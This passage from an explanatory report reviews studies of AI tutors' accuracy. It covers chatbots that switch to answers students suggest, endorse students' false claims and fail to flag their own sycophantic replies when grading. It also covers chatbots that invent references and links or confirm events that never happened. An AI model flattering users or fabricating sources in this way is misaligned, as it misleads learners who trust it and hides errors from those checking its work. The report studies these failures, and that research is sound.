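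This also makes the replies hard to mark. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both the tutors and the graders, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. The two authors settled all 530 disagreements between the graders and judged the reply sycophantic in 520 of them. They then checked 98 replies that both graders had passed, and failed ten. If the same share of the other passed replies deserved to fail, the overall rate of sycophancy would be about 23% instead of 14%.

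That estimate depends on the paper's standard, which some teachers would find too strict. When a student's notes said that minimum wages have no effect on employment, GPT-5.2 told the student to treat that as the correct answer for the course. Economists do disagree about the size of the effect, and a tutor has some reason to respect a course's conventions. But the student had claimed that a minimum wage never causes unemployment, and the reply did not correct that claim.

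A student can influence a chatbot's answer just by mentioning a possible one. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, put 14,042 multiple-choice questions to five OpenAI models, with and without a short remark such as "Is it distance decay?" A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and a right one raised it by up to about as much. The largest changes in both directions were in GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model. Across all kinds of remark, it switched to an answer the student had mentioned 18.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and 4.4% for GPT-4o.

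These models are now old and had to reply with a single letter. But the pattern is bad for teaching, because students who already know the answer get more accurate help than those who don't. In the news test, too, chatbots often based their answers on a false detail in the question. A student who wants an independent check can ask the question in a new conversation without mentioning their own answer.

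### References that do not exist, and real ones with mistakes

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a paper in *JMIR Mental Health*, Linardon (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for six short literature reviews on three mental disorders, then looked up all 176 references. The paper's figures don't support the headline that the technology site Tech.co ran on its story about the study that November, "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time" (Mallett, *Study*, 2025).

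| | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | 35 | 19.9% |
| Real, with at least one wrong detail | 64 | 36.4% |
| Real and fully correct | 77 | 43.8% |

So one in five references was invented. Adding the real references that had errors brings the share to 56%, hence "more than half". Mallett's summary also gives 141 as the number of references with errors, but that is the number of real references, and 64 of those had errors. The paper itself wrongly describes 56% as "nearly two-thirds".

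A student can still easily find a real paper by its title if the reference gives the wrong page number. The most common mistake in real references was in the DOI, a code that links to a paper online. If the reference is invented, there is no such paper to find. GPT-4o supplied a DOI for 33 of the 35 invented references. Of those codes, 21 opened a real paper on an unrelated subject, so a student who checked only that the link worked would have been reassured.

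GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which have been studied much less. This fits Kalai and colleagues' theory about rare facts.

Newer models do not always invent fewer references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references without web search and checked nearly 70,000 of the references against three scholarly databases. The share without a match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, up from 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. A check of 75 unmatched references found that eight were real, so these shares probably overstate the rate of invented references by about a tenth. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may do better.

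Every model did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for recent works, which students often need for essays, than when asked for foundational ones. Naser also found that when at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time, though agreement doesn't show that the work supports the student's point.

Chatbots with web search have a similar problem with links that don't open. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten older models and research tools and found that 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. The worst was Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which writes long reports and gave 113 addresses per question. On another set of questions, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links failed to open, as did 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 4.2%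 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some of those links were to pages that had once existed.

This fault is fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave the same three models a tool that tests links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20% of links, but most of those the researchers sampled worked in an ordinary browser. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the answer, as HalluHard showed.

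### Which errors have become rare

Wrong final answers to school algebra problems should now be rare, because GPT-4o already solved 97% of Gupta and colleagues' problems and current models are much better at mathematics. Companies can also avoid dead links by having their chatbots check them.

There is less reason to think the other errors have gone. In 2026, small models without search still commonly invented references. The successors to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may resist pressure better, but Kasneci and Kasneci did not test them. Nobody appears to have repeated Gupta and colleagues' dialogue test with the latest models, or to have published error rates for the study modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Better problem-solving should reduce wrong steps, but a model may still fail to recognise that a student's unusual method is correct.

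Research on dedicated tutors has concentrated on how much students learn rather than how accurate the tutors are. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) calls the results so far discouraging. It cites Oreopoulos and Low's two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in daily remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools. Only 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Even correct hints can't do much for a student who gives the tutor nothing to respond to.

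### Why learners miss mistakes

A student can't check a step without the knowledge they are trying to acquire. The Turkish experiment suggests that many students don't check even when they could. The students knew arithmetic fairly well, so they should have caught more of GPT Base's arithmetic errors than its logical ones, but both kinds lowered their practice marks by similar amounts. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students either could not detect the errors or would not make the effort. The researchers didn't ask students to look for mistakes, so the experiment can't show how many students would have found them if they had tried.

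Good teaching isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. Gupta and colleagues' reviewers rated 93% of GPT-4's dialogues as high-quality tutoring, although fewer than half were free of errors. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025), the larger models' replies to students' mistakes were rated close in quality to those of expert human tutors. Students who judge a tutor by its clarity and encouragement will trust it even when it is wrong.

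Even experienced researchers miss errors in fluent answers. For *Plausibility as Failure*, a team of academics asked four chatbots about things that did not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Le Chat said the charter was adopted in May 2025 and listed the changes it had supposedly introduced. Gemini correctly said the charter did not exist, but still listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made. It also confirmed that an invented summit on AI and democracy had taken place in Brussels, and described its outcomes.

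None of the three evaluators objected to Gemini's answer about the charter, although they knew the purpose of the study. The research team considered the list in the answer speculative, though one could defend the answer as a correction followed by related information. In earlier rounds, the evaluators tended to score longer answers with more references higher, even when the references were poor. Three people are too few to give a detection rate, but a student who has never heard of the charter has even less reason to doubt the answer.

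Students can do some checks with little knowledge of the subject. They can put −3 into x² = 9 and see that it works, or search a library catalogue for the exact title of a paper. Neither check would catch a faulty explanation that ends in the right answer, and about a third of Gupta and colleagues' dialogues contained one.
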